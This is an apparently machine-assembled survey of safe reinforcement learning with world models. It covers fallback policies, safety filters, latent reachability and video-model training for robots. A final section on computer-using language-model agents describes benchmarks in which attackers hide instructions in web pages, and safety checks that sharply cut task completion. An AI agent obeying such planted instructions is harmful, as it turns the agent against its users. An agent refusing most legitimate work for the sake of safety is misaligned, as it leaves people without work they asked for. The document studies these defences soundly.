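A newly initialised network cannot distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones, so each agent had a warm-up period of 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, in which violations did not count. As and colleagues compare this to practice in a controlled or supervised setting, and note that it made up less than 5% of all the data. Even so, 200 unprotected episodes would be too many for a robot that a single mistake could wreck.

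As and colleagues ran each agent with ten random seeds in the main tests, which also included SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint far less than BSRP-Lag, LAMBDA and constrained policy optimisation. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, and As and colleagues attribute the difference to the caution needed to stay safe. With a four-legged robot, ActSafe again stayed safe and earned moderately less reward than LAMBDA.

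The benefit of the expansion stage is clearest when rewards are rare. As and colleagues changed three Safety Gym tasks so that the agent received little or no guidance until it was near its target. In all three, ActSafe did much better than a version that pursued the task's reward from the start, and exceeded the budget only once.

In a further task, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far from the centre. It received a reward only when the pole was upright and the cart was central, and it was penalised for large actions. Agents that acted at random or pursued only the reward found no useful policy. An agent that added an exploration bonus to the reward found one, but ActSafe performed better.

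Safety limits seemed to speed up learning on this task. After a million steps, ActSafe had learned enough about the dynamics to find an optimal policy, but OPAX, which explores without regard to safety, had not. OPAX found one with 1.25 million steps. ActSafe had a smaller region to explore and so reached the rewarding states sooner, according to As and colleagues. This advantage depends on the rewarding states being inside the region the agent may visit.

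### Trying a policy before knowing that it is safe

ActSafe has to establish that a whole policy is safe before running it. This can be needlessly strict, because an agent can often stop partway through. Growing a safe set step by step also fails when a dangerous gap separates two safe regions. For example, a two-legged robot might walk and run safely but fall at the speeds in between.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses such gaps with a backup policy, though it does not use a world model. It first learns from which states a known policy can keep the robot safe. It then tries settings that may be unsafe, and switches to this backup as soon as the robot reaches the border of those states. If the trial ends without a switch, the algorithm has found a new safe region. Baumann and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, this method finds the best safe policy overall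 while avoiding failures with high probability. They demonstrated it on a real pendulum attached to a rotating arm.

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues presented in January 2026, combines a similar idea with a learned world model. It starts with a fallback policy, a cautious policy that meets the budget but may perform poorly. Before each real action, SOOPER adds the cost already spent in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come. The agent may take its proposed action only if

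$$\underbrace{\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k}_{\text{cost spent}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{pessimistic cost to come}} \;<\; d$$

Otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 4. If the discounted forecast is 5, the total is 9 and the agent continues. If it is 7, the total is 11 and the fallback policy takes control.

The forecast $Q_c(s_t,a_t)$ is the predicted cost of taking the proposed action once and then following the fallback policy, with a penalty for the model's uncertainty. SOOPER therefore needs to check only whether the fallback policy could still finish the episode within the budget after one more action, not whether the agent's own policy is safe.

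At the start of an episode, the fallback policy meets the budget by assumption. The agent then acts for itself only when the check has established that the fallback could take over afterwards. So if an action fails the check, the fallback can still keep the expected cost within the budget from the agent's current position. Like ActSafe's guarantee, this one holds with high probability if the model set contains the true dynamics, and it relies on similar assumptions about continuity, noise and smoothness.

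With SOOPER, the delivery robot could explore the edge route a little at a time. It might drive the first metre, where it could still brake and return to the wide route, and turn back as soon as the forecast reached 0.05. Even an unfinished trip would provide data about the surface near the edge.

### Why imagined episodes end at the handover

SOOPER runs the same check while the agent trains in the world model, but ends the imagined episode when the fallback policy would take control. The agent then receives a final reward, a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from that state onwards.

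Suppose an imagined car can drive straight towards its goal between two obstacles. It earns a reward of 4 before the check hands over control, and the cautious fallback policy would earn another 3, so the route is worth 7. A detour that never triggers the fallback earns 9. The agent learns to take the detour because after a handover it earns only the fallback's modest return.

As real data make the model more certain, its forecast for the straight route may drop from 7 to 5. With 4 of the budget of 10 already used, the check now lets the car continue. The imagined episode no longer ends early, and if the whole route earns 12, the agent switches to it. The agent gradually relies less on its fallback policy because it learns to avoid handovers that reduce its reward, and the remaining handovers become rarer as the model becomes more certain.

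Wendl and colleagues tested this by letting imagined episodes continue past the handover. In the cart-pole and race-car tasks, the resulting agent still incurred high costs and failed to reach the best safe performance. It collected rewards in these episodes for behaviour that the real check would have interrupted, so nothing in training discouraged that behaviour. When imagined episodes ended at the handover, the agent used the fallback policy less and less during training.

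SAILR, an earlier method described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), also replaces unsafe actions with those of a backup policy. It then trains an ordinary reinforcement learner with no separate safety constraint. SOOPER keeps this advantage because early termination replaces the constraint during training. SAILR uses a hand-chosen reward at a handover, whereas SOOPER calculates it from the fallback policy's predicted return.

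SOOPER also has no separate expansion stage. The agent maximises the imagined reward plus an exploration bonus for uncertainty, so it works on its task while it gathers the data that enlarge the safe set. In the cart-pole task, the agent explored too little to expand the set when the bonus was too small, and wasted time exploring when it was too large.

### Performing well while learning

ActSafe's theorem covers safety in every episode but reward only at the end. During the expansion stage, the agent ignores its task, so its performance can be arbitrarily poor. For example, a delivery robot could spend a thousand trips learning how it slides without delivering anything, and the guarantee would still hold.

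For SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues bound the cumulative regret, measured against the best safe policy. Over $N$ episodes it grows no faster than

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

up to a constant. $\Gamma$ measures how much the data can teach the model, as $\gamma_n$ does in ActSafe's theorem. If $\Gamma$ barely grows, the average loss per episode shrinks about as fast as in DOPE's bound. The agent therefore can't go on performing badly for long, as it could if only its final policy counted.

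The bound guarantees a shrinking average loss only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of the number of episodes. This holds for very smooth dynamics but not necessarily for rougher ones.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

SOOPER needs a fallback policy that stays safe even when its training conditions differ from reality. For most of the simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues used *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a method for moving policies from simulators to real robots. *SPiDR* trains a policy on many versions of a simulator with different physical properties, such as motor strength or pole length, and adds a penalty to the cost where their predictions of what happens next differ.

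Wendl and colleagues then let SOOPER continue learning in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback. The tasks included a walking humanoid, a navigation task with obstacles and a race car. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard methods for constrained problems, all starting from the same fallback policy. SOOPER met the constraint throughout learning in all five tasks. It also improved on the fallback at least as much as any other method that stayed within the budget. The comparison did not include ActSafe, so SOOPER's advantage over that method is theoretical for now.

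SOOPER also stayed within its budget in a cart-pole task with camera images, and in a navigation task where the fallback policy came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator. In another navigation task, it reached the best performance with each of three fallback policies, which varied in how cautious they were. The fallback policy therefore needs to be safe but doesn't need to perform well.

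A good fallback policy can also guide exploration. In one experiment, the agent had to find a goal half the size of the one its fallback policy had trained on. SOOPER learned the task much faster than an agent that started from the same policy but braked whenever it was in danger. Both met the constraint. Agents that started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes with either fallback.

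The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and position measurements. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and SOOPER continued training on the car itself. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds. By the end, the car earned about twice as much reward as with the fallback policy, and it met the safety constraint throughout learning.

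In a repeat of the test, SOOPER used a fallback policy trained on 25,000 steps recorded on the real car, or roughly ten minutes of driving. It again improved on the fallback and met the constraint. This version still needed a simulator, since the policy that collected the recordings had been trained in one.

The car could meet the constraint even if it sometimes touched a tyre. The cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch had a much lower cost than a crash at full speed. The budget applied to the expected total cost, and the reported costs are averages over the five runs. This constraint is sensible for protecting a small car, but it would be too weak if any contact could kill someone.

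SOOPER controls expected cost, and Wendl and colleagues leave for future work the stricter requirement that the agent avoid particular states with high probability. The method also assumes that the agent learns in episodes, with a reset to a new starting state after each one. Neither the safety guarantee nor the regret bound covers an agent that has to learn in a single continuous run.

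## Stopping before failure becomes unavoidable

SOOPER lets the agent choose its own actions only while its fallback policy could still keep the expected cost within the budget. If even one failure is unacceptable, the test must be stricter and allow an action only if the agent can still avoid failure altogether afterward.

### Doomed before the crash

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, and there is no room to swerve. The brakes slow the car by 8 m/s every second, so it needs 2.5 seconds and 25 m to stop. A collision is already unavoidable, even though the car has not hit anyone yet.

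*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a failure but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. A state is recoverable, or viable, if at least one sequence of actions still avoids failure. In a random environment, a rare disturbance could eventually cause a failure from almost any state. Eisele and colleagues therefore call a state viable if some policy can avoid failure with high probability for a limited number of steps.

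Engineers can usually define a crash, but they seldom know which states make one unavoidable, because that depends on how the system moves. An agent can identify these states with a world model if it predicts far enough ahead. If the car makes ten decisions per second and imagines ten steps, each rollout covers one second. Even under full braking, the car travels 16 m in that time, so the rollout ends 4 m short of the pedestrian and contains no collision. The agent therefore approves an action that makes a crash unavoidable, even though every prediction was correct. The real car hits the pedestrian during the 14th step, at about 9 m/s. A rollout of 25 steps would have been enough, because by then the braking car has either stopped or hit something.

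### How large a penalty makes safety optimal

Thomas and colleagues assume that the environment is deterministic, that an engineer has specified which states are failures, and that every irrecoverable state leads to failure within $H$ steps. In their version of the task, a failed agent stays in the failed state forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. They then work out how large $C$ must be.

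1. An action that leads to a doomed state can earn at most $r_{\max}$ per step for $H$ steps, followed by $-C$ forever. Its return is therefore at most
$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

2. After a safe action, the agent can avoid failure forever. Even if it earns only the lowest reward at every step, its return is $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$.

3. The safe action is always better if the first return is below the second. Rearranging gives
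$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty $C$ must exceed about 0.11 for $H = 10$ and about 151 for $H = 500$. The agent receives this penalty at every step after a failure, so the discounted totals are about 11 and 15,100. The longer horizon requires a larger penalty because discounting reduces a penalty 500 steps away to less than 1% of its immediate weight.

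This result solves how to choose a penalty when no failure is acceptable, but only for an agent that has found the optimal policy in a deterministic world. In a random world, one action might carry a 4.9% risk of failure and another 5.1%. However large the penalty, two risks can be close enough that a difference in reward decides the choice. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random environments, but its formula requires $q\gamma^H > p$, where $p$ is the risk at which an action counts as irrecoverable and $q$ is the least probability that such an action leads to failure within $H$ steps. Their definitions imply that $q \le p$, so this condition cannot hold and the formula gives no usable penalty.

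The deterministic result also extends to imperfect models. The model predicts a set of possible next states, and the agent judges each action by the worst of them. If the set always contains the true next state, and at least one action has a pessimistic return of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the action with the highest pessimistic return is safe. Far from the data, the sets may be so wide that no action reaches this threshold, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

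The practical algorithm, SMBPO, uses an ensemble of models and ten-step rollouts. It averages over the models, so the theorem does not cover it. Judging by the worst model was too cautious and hampered exploration. Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that had to run forward, three without falling over and the fourth without touching the ground with its head. Over five seeds, SMBPO earned similar or higher returns than four safe learners without a world model, with a fraction of their violations. The same learner without the penalty learned about as fast but failed more often. Larger penalties reduced failures further but slowed learning. The agent still had to fail sometimes, partly because it collected its first data with random actions.

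### Checking every action

A penalty changes the policy only through training, so an untrained policy can still drive into the pedestrian. A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it would make failure unavoidable. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe a standard way to define the recoverable states for such a filter:

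1. The designer chooses a fallback policy, such as full braking, and a set of resting states in which that policy can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still off the road.

2. The filter predicts the state that the proposed action leads to.

3. From there, it simulates the fallback policy for $H$ steps. The state counts as recoverable if the rollout contains no failure and ends in a resting state.

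4. If the state is recoverable, the agent carries out its action. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

If the predictions are correct and the agent starts in a recoverable state, it stays in the recoverable set. Whenever the filter rejects an action, the previous check has already found a safe way out from the current state.

Even with a short rollout, the filter no longer approves actions that make failure unavoidable, because a car that is still moving after ten steps fails the check. But the same rule limits the car to 8 m/s even on an empty road, since that is the highest speed from which it can stop in ten steps. The filter also rejects states from which braking would fail but swerving would succeed.

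### Dyna-SAuR

Designing a good fallback policy by hand takes a lot of knowledge about the system. Eisele and colleagues instead have a filter learn in imagination which actions to forbid, in a system called Dyna-SAuR. It starts from a definition of failure and a set of recorded data, and then repeats the following steps:

1. It trains an ensemble on all the real data so far. States and actions count as certain if the entropy measure of uncertainty is below a threshold.

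2. It trains the filter entirely inside the model. The current control policy and random noise propose actions, and the filter learns to keep the imagined system away from failures and inside the certain area.

3. It trains a new control policy with the filter in place, both in the model and over 40,000 steps in the real environment.

4. It adds the new real data to the store and starts again. As the model improves, the certain area grows, so the next filter can allow more.

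The filter corrects an action as little as possible. It makes one straight cut through the range of possible actions, forbids everything on one side, and moves a forbidden action to the nearest allowed one. On a cart-pole, the action is a force between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). If the pole is tipping to the right, the filter might require a force of at least 0.2, so it would change a proposed force of −0.5 to 0.2. A single cut cannot forbid driving straight ahead while allowing a sharp turn to either side. Eisele and colleagues justify using a single cut for systems whose response is linear in the action and leave other systems to future work.

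During training, the filter earns 1 for every imagined step that is both safe and certain. When it leaves that region, it receives $-1/(1-\gamma)$, which is −100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, and the rollout ends. Its expected return, $Q$, gives a lower limit on the expected number of steps $T$ before it leaves:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \;\ge\; \log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{1-(1-\gamma)\,Q}{2}\right)$$

A return of 0 corresponds to at least 69 steps and a return of 90 to at least 298. These numbers describe the model, so they apply to reality only if the model is accurate throughout the area classed as certain.

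A filter could maximise this return by forbidding almost everything, so training also penalises strictness. Many imagined rollouts start shortly before an earlier imagined failure, 10 to 50 steps before it in the cart-pole task. This is meant to train the filter in states where it can still prevent the failure, because it can't learn prevention from states where failure is already unavoidable.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten seeds on two simulated tasks. In the first, a cart had to reach a goal near the end of its track without running off the track or letting its pole lean too far. In the second, a two-legged Walker had to move forward while keeping its body within limits on height and tilt. Once the Walker has jumped too hard, nothing it does in the air can keep it below the height limit.

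On the cart-pole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per seed and earned more reward than the other safe methods. On both tasks it had at least 100 times fewer failures than a standard Lagrangian learner, an earlier learned filter and a model-based learner with no safety mechanism. The learner with no safety mechanism earned the most reward on both tasks.

These counts exclude failures during the initial data collection, which had no safety constraints. A simple balancing controller collected 30,000 steps for the cart-pole, and a partly trained agent collected 4 million for the Walker. Both took a random action at every second step. The comparison is fair because the researchers also excluded failures during an equally long initial period for the other methods, but on a physical robot those failures would still matter.

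The certain area expanded a long way on the cart-pole, where the goal lay far outside the initial data. It grew less on the Walker, where the reward plateaued at about the level of the Lagrangian learner. Eisele and colleagues conclude that Dyna-SAuR does not yet expand the certain area efficiently in systems with many state variables.

### Spills and toppling blocks

Some failures are easy to see but hard to define in terms of positions and speeds. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that pulls up an open bag of sweets by its closed end. Once the robot has pulled too hard, the sweets will spill even if it slows down or turns the bag.

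Their latent safety filter works with the compact codes that a world model produces from camera images. A classifier learns from labelled images to give each code $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the image shows a failure. Reachability analysis then calculates whether failure is still avoidable:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a} V(z')\Big\}$$

Here $z'$ is the predicted code after action $a$. Suppose the bag is still full, so $\ell = 1$, but $V = -1$ after every possible action. Then $V$ is also $-1$ in the current state, and failure is unavoidable. Unlike an ordinary return, which adds up rewards, $V$ is the lowest value of $\ell$ along the best available path. The agent learns $V$ and a matching fallback policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Before each real action, the filter predicts the next code and switches to the fallback policy if $V$ at that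 code is too low.

In one simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In a recorded failure, $V$ became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected nothing until they had fallen at step 28. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

Nakamura and colleagues compared it with a filter that used the same world model but estimated the probability of a violation, as constrained methods do. With a risk limit of 0.1, that filter failed in 28% of trials. With a limit of 0.05, it still failed in 22% and left the task unfinished in 70%.

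They then tested the latent filter on a real arm. They deliberately trained a careless policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted a sealed bag by the wrong end. When the bag was open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 runs, and in 3 of those it spilled only one. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in total with or without it.

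The filter also worked with bags of a different colour and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer than the Skittles bags in its training data. It seems to cope better with changes in how a bag looks than with changes in how it moves. The world model also needed 150 real recordings of spills. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can prevent only failures the model can predict.

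### When the filter trusts a wrong prediction

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that such a filter can miss a danger that is absent from the world model's training data. In one example, the data did not include a car entering a certain forbidden area. When the imagined car drove in, the model predicted that it would jump instantly to a safe place, so the filter did not detect the failure.

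Their version, UNISafe, treats high epistemic uncertainty as a failure. It replaces the margin with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\}$$

where $u$ is the disagreement within an ensemble, $\varepsilon$ is the most disagreement the filter accepts, and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The fallback policy therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. Seo and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ using recordings kept out of training, so that familiar situations rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms, but it does not guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar danger.

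In 1,000 simulated trials in which an arm pulled the middle block out of a stack of three, the results were as follows.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with randomness counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the plain latent filter, but it intervened five times as often. Counting randomness as uncertainty prevented slightly more failures but left far more trials unfinished. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had brought down the tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the plain filter.

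An ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as the model predicted in a slippery zone absent from the training data. Disagreement stayed low, and the car crashed with both the plain filter and UNISafe. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with the next camera image. When recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of possible next states and uses the lowest $V$ among them. It detected the faster movement and steered the car away in time. This works only if the errors appear before the danger does, so it would not help a robot that first loses its grip at the platform's edge.

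If the code leaves out the hazard, the filter may have to either allow both a safe action and a fatal one or refuse both. Mootz and colleagues measured the resulting loss by grouping similar codes and actions into cells. If 150 of 1,000 safe recorded actions share a cell with an unsafe one, any filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 15% of the safe actions to stop all the unsafe ones. Of the three designs they compared in a navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels mixed up the fewest safe and unsafe cases. Its filter refused the fewest safe actions, and the agent using it reached the most goals.

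### Filtering actions or constraining the policy

A CMDP's budget may allow occasional failures, but a correct filter prevents every failure that is avoidable from the starting state, whatever the policy proposes. It can therefore protect a robot whose policy is still almost random, provided the filter is ready before learning begins. A learned filter gives only a statistical guarantee. Mootz and colleagues can limit the probability of approving an unsafe action to, say, 1%, but the chance of approving at least one grows if the policy keeps proposing them.

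A budget suits harm that is acceptable in small amounts. The delivery robot could scrape a kerb now and then to save time, and a CMDP can account for those scrapes over a whole trip. A filter checks only whether failure is still avoidable, so it cannot limit how many scrapes occur. It also tends to act late. Nakamura and colleagues note that their filter intervenes only at the last moment, then steers away from danger as hard as it can, without regard for the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) proposes smoother corrections instead. A designer can use both methods, with a filter to prevent falls and a budget to limit scrapes.

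Filtering can also distort what the agent learns. Suppose the delivery robot proposes driving at 1 m/s near the edge, and the filter reduces this to 0.4 m/s. If the training data record the proposed speed instead of the actual one, the world model learns that the robot can stop from 1 m/s in the distance it needs to stop from 0.4 m/s. The policy also earns the reward for a safe trip after proposing a dangerous speed, so the reward doesn't discourage such proposals, and the robot may crash if someone later removes the filter.

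Dyna-SAuR deals with both problems. It trains the world model on the action the system carried out, and the policy on the action it proposed. It also subtracts the size of the correction from the policy's reward. In the cart-pole example, changing −0.5 to 0.2 reduces the policy's reward by 0.7. This penalty discourages proposals that need correcting, but also exploration near the filter's boundary, where new data would enlarge the certain area most.

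Eisele and colleagues suggest exploring actively to improve the model, and Seo and colleagues suggest rewarding uncertainty. Either would draw the policy towards the boundary, but the filter would still block any action above its uncertainty threshold. The region where the model is certain would therefore have to grow through data collected inside it, as ActSafe's safe set does.

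## Large video and language models as predictors of danger

The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues prevented spills only after its world model had learned from 150 recordings of them. A large pretrained model might need fewer examples because it has already learned from a huge collection of videos, images or text. Such collections show or describe broken glass, kitchen fires and car crashes, so the model may predict hazards the agent has never encountered.

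A video model learns to produce footage that resembles its training videos, which doesn't ensure that its predictions are right. Chen and Zhu distinguish blurred textures, which only look bad, from footage that looks convincing but breaks physical laws, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. Convincing footage may also fail to follow the chosen action. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can generate a coherent future and still rank the candidate actions wrongly. If the delivery robot's model shows a safe stop whether the robot brakes or accelerates, the robot can't use the video to choose between the two.

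### Finding unsafe behaviour in generated video

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) tests how well a video model predicts what real robots do. The team fine-tuned Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings. The fine-tuned model takes a camera image and a sequence of planned poses, and generates the frames that should follow. An image editor can first add an unfamiliar object to the scene, so nobody has to put a real knife or hot pan in front of the robot.

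The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a two-armed robot's policy. The model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. A correct ranking is enough to choose the better of two policies, but staying within a safety budget requires knowing the actual risk.

The team also generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. The robot behaved unsafely in some generated videos, and the team reproduced examples of this behavior on real hardware. These tests reveal faults in a finished policy but do not train a safer one.

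### SafeDojo

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model for the training itself. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It has already learned from collision-free demonstrations. The world model is Wan 2.2, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned so that its frames depend on the robot's movements. Training then works as follows:

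1. Starting from one camera image and an instruction, the policy attempts the task 16 times inside the video model. It proposes eight small movements at a time.

2. The video model generates one frame for each movement. The policy continues from the generated scene, for up to 240 steps in most tasks and 512 in the longest.

3. A classifier scores every frame for task success, and the average score is the attempt's reward $r_i$.

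4. A small network called the safety head estimates the probability that the arm touches an obstacle during each movement. The average of the 16 highest probabilities is the attempt's cost $c_i$.

5. The policy shifts towards attempts that did better than the rest of the group.

The score for attempt $i$ is

$$\frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r} \;-\; \eta\,\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

where the bars are averages over the 16 attempts and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$ are standard deviations. The weight $\eta$ works like SafeDreamer's Lagrange multiplier and rises when the average cost exceeds a budget of 0.2. Suppose an attempt is one standard deviation above average in reward and two above average in cost. With $\eta = 0.2$ it scores 0.6, so the policy learns to repeat it. With $\eta = 0.6$ it scores −0.2, and the policy learns to avoid it.

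The starting value of $\eta$ matters because training has only 20 to 100 updates, and each can raise $\eta$ by at most 0.04. In one task, the robot finished without touching the obstacle in 38% of runs when $\eta$ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2, and 26% at 0.6.

The budget is also loose enough to allow an attempt with three certain contacts and no other risk, since its cost is 3/16, or about 0.19.

The safety signal comes from a physics simulator, which recorded whether the arm touched an obstacle. For each group of four tasks, the researchers used 750 simulated runs with collisions and 750 without. The safety head therefore learns what counts as danger from labelled accidents, while the video model's pretraining helps predict how the scene will look.

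To evaluate eight movements, the safety head uses the movements and the video model's compact encoding from just before them. It doesn't use the frames generated for those movements. Adding the frames raised safe completion only from 48% to 50% in one task, and using them alone lowered it to 36%. The video seems to matter mainly because it carries each attempt forward to later situations.

### What SafeDojo achieved

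The simulated tests used a robot arm with an obstacle in its way. Typical tasks were putting a bowl on a plate or groceries in a basket. In Level I the obstacle stood close to the target object, and in Level II it stood further away but on the arm's path. Training used only Level I.

The experiments compared SafeDojo with its starting policy and several alternatives. AEGIS adds a safety filter based on scene geometry. SafeVLA learns by trial and error in the simulator under a safety constraint, and WMPO trains in a video model for reward alone. The table gives percentages of runs, averaged over 16 tasks per level.

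| Policy | Level I: completed | Level I: completed without contact | Level I: no contact | Level II: completed without contact | Level II: no contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 43.4 | 70.6 |
| AEGIS | 32.4 | 28.5 | 81.5 | 30.5 | 88.5 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 75.9 |
| WMPO | 60.6 | 44.9 | 64.4 | 46.1 | 68.3 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 | 53.3 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 73.8 |

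SafeDojo completed the most tasks without contact, but most of its lead over SafeVLA came from completing more tasks rather than avoiding more collisions. It touched an obstacle in about 27% of Level I runs, compared with 29% for SafeVLA. In Level II, SafeVLA had slightly fewer runs with contact than SafeDojo. AEGIS collided least but often failed to finish.

The results on real robot arms were more impressive. With a box in the way, SafeDojo completed 70% of 50 trials without contact, compared with 36% for SafeVLA and 10% for the starting policy. The researchers adapted SafeDojo to the real robot with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no recordings of real accidents. They advise caution because each task had only ten trials.

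SafeDojo also needs fewer accidents during training. It used 750 unsafe simulated runs for a whole group of tasks, while a single SafeVLA policy went through 4,282. But SafeDojo depends on a simulator that can detect contact, and its yes-or-no labels do not distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

### VLM-SAFE

A pretrained model can also supply the safety labels. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rated recorded driving scenes with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The model, Qwen-VL, received a front camera image and the car's speed and returned a safety score from 0 to 1. The instructions gave reference scores, such as 1.0 for an empty highway, 0.7 for ordinary city traffic and 0.2 for a pedestrian in the car's lane.

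Qwen-VL scored each scene once, before training. A world model based on DreamerV3 then learned to predict these scores along with reward and cost, so the car does not need the large model while driving. The agent did no exploring of its own and learned entirely from fixed data that well-trained DreamerV3 agents had collected in a driving simulator.

The safety score $\alpha(s)$ controls how strongly the policy learns from reward in state $s$. Each recorded action gets the weight

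$$\big(\epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\,\alpha(s)\big)\; e^{\beta A_r(s,a)}$$

where $A_r$ is how much better the action is than average for reward, $\beta$ sets how much that matters, and $\epsilon$ keeps the weight above zero. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a score of 0.2 reduces every weight in that state to 28% of its full value. The score slows reward-seeking in dangerous scenes, but it doesn't favour braking over accelerating, because it multiplies the weights of both by the same amount. A separate cost penalty has to discourage the dangerous action.

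Adding the scores lowered the average cost in all six types of driving task. It fell from 21.6 to 18.8 on a four-lane road and from 46.4 to 42.1 in navigation, for example, but both reduced costs were still well above the limit of 10. The car completed only 20% of the four-lane drives and 1% of the navigation drives. A standard method for learning from fixed data completed 59% of the four-lane drives and none of the navigation drives, with a higher cost in both tasks. VLM-SAFE had the lowest cost of the five methods in three of the six task types. Results varied widely between runs.

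Qwen-VL's scores generally fell as the simulator's measure of risk rose, but some scenes with an imminent or actual collision received high scores. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model is poor at recognising simulated accidents, and that a front camera can't show a car hitting from behind. They therefore capped the score at 0.4, the score for a yellow light in Qwen-VL's instructions, whenever the simulator reported extreme risk. A real car would need another way to detect the cases that the simulator flagged.

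Qwen-VL can label a whole dataset without taking up anyone's time, a clear advantage over the human judges in ReQueST and DROPJ. However, its known errors are on dangerous scenes, where wrong labels did by far the most damage in the DROPJ experiments.

### Predicting what a computer action will do

Language-model agents operate computers by choosing clicks and commands, some of which cannot be undone. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to make one project run. The project works, but other programs that depended on the old version break.

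SafePred uses a second language model as the world model. Before each action, this model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, recent steps and a list of safety rules. It predicts the next screen and the long-term effect in words, then identifies any rules the action would break. If the risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its action and its plan.

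An agent based on GPT-4o followed the safety rules in 99% of the desktop tasks in OS-Harm, up from 87%. In WASP, where attackers hide instructions in web pages, the share rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks in both tests.

These figures are weaker evidence about delayed harm than they seem, because Chen and colleagues class all the WASP attacks as immediate risks. In the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, compliance rose from 93.2% to 100%, which appears to mean three fewer violations in 44 tasks. With a simple safety instruction, compliance also reached 100%, but the agent completed only 2% of the tasks.

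SafePred protects a trained agent while it works but does not make the agent's training safer. The same is true of *SeerGuard* (2026), which screens instructions to phone-using agents and predicts the consequences of their actions.

A broader test found less consistent benefits. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer agents with either no predictions, optional predictions or a compulsory check that could block actions. In digital office work, the compulsory check raised all four safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but three of the agents completed less of their work. In simulated household tasks, safe completion rose from 20% to 33% for one agent and fell for the other three. The check used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) in the office tasks and 3.2 times as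 many in the household tasks.

Several of the predictors missed many more risks when asked about later actions than about the next one. Their overall accuracy often stayed fairly high because most actions were safe.

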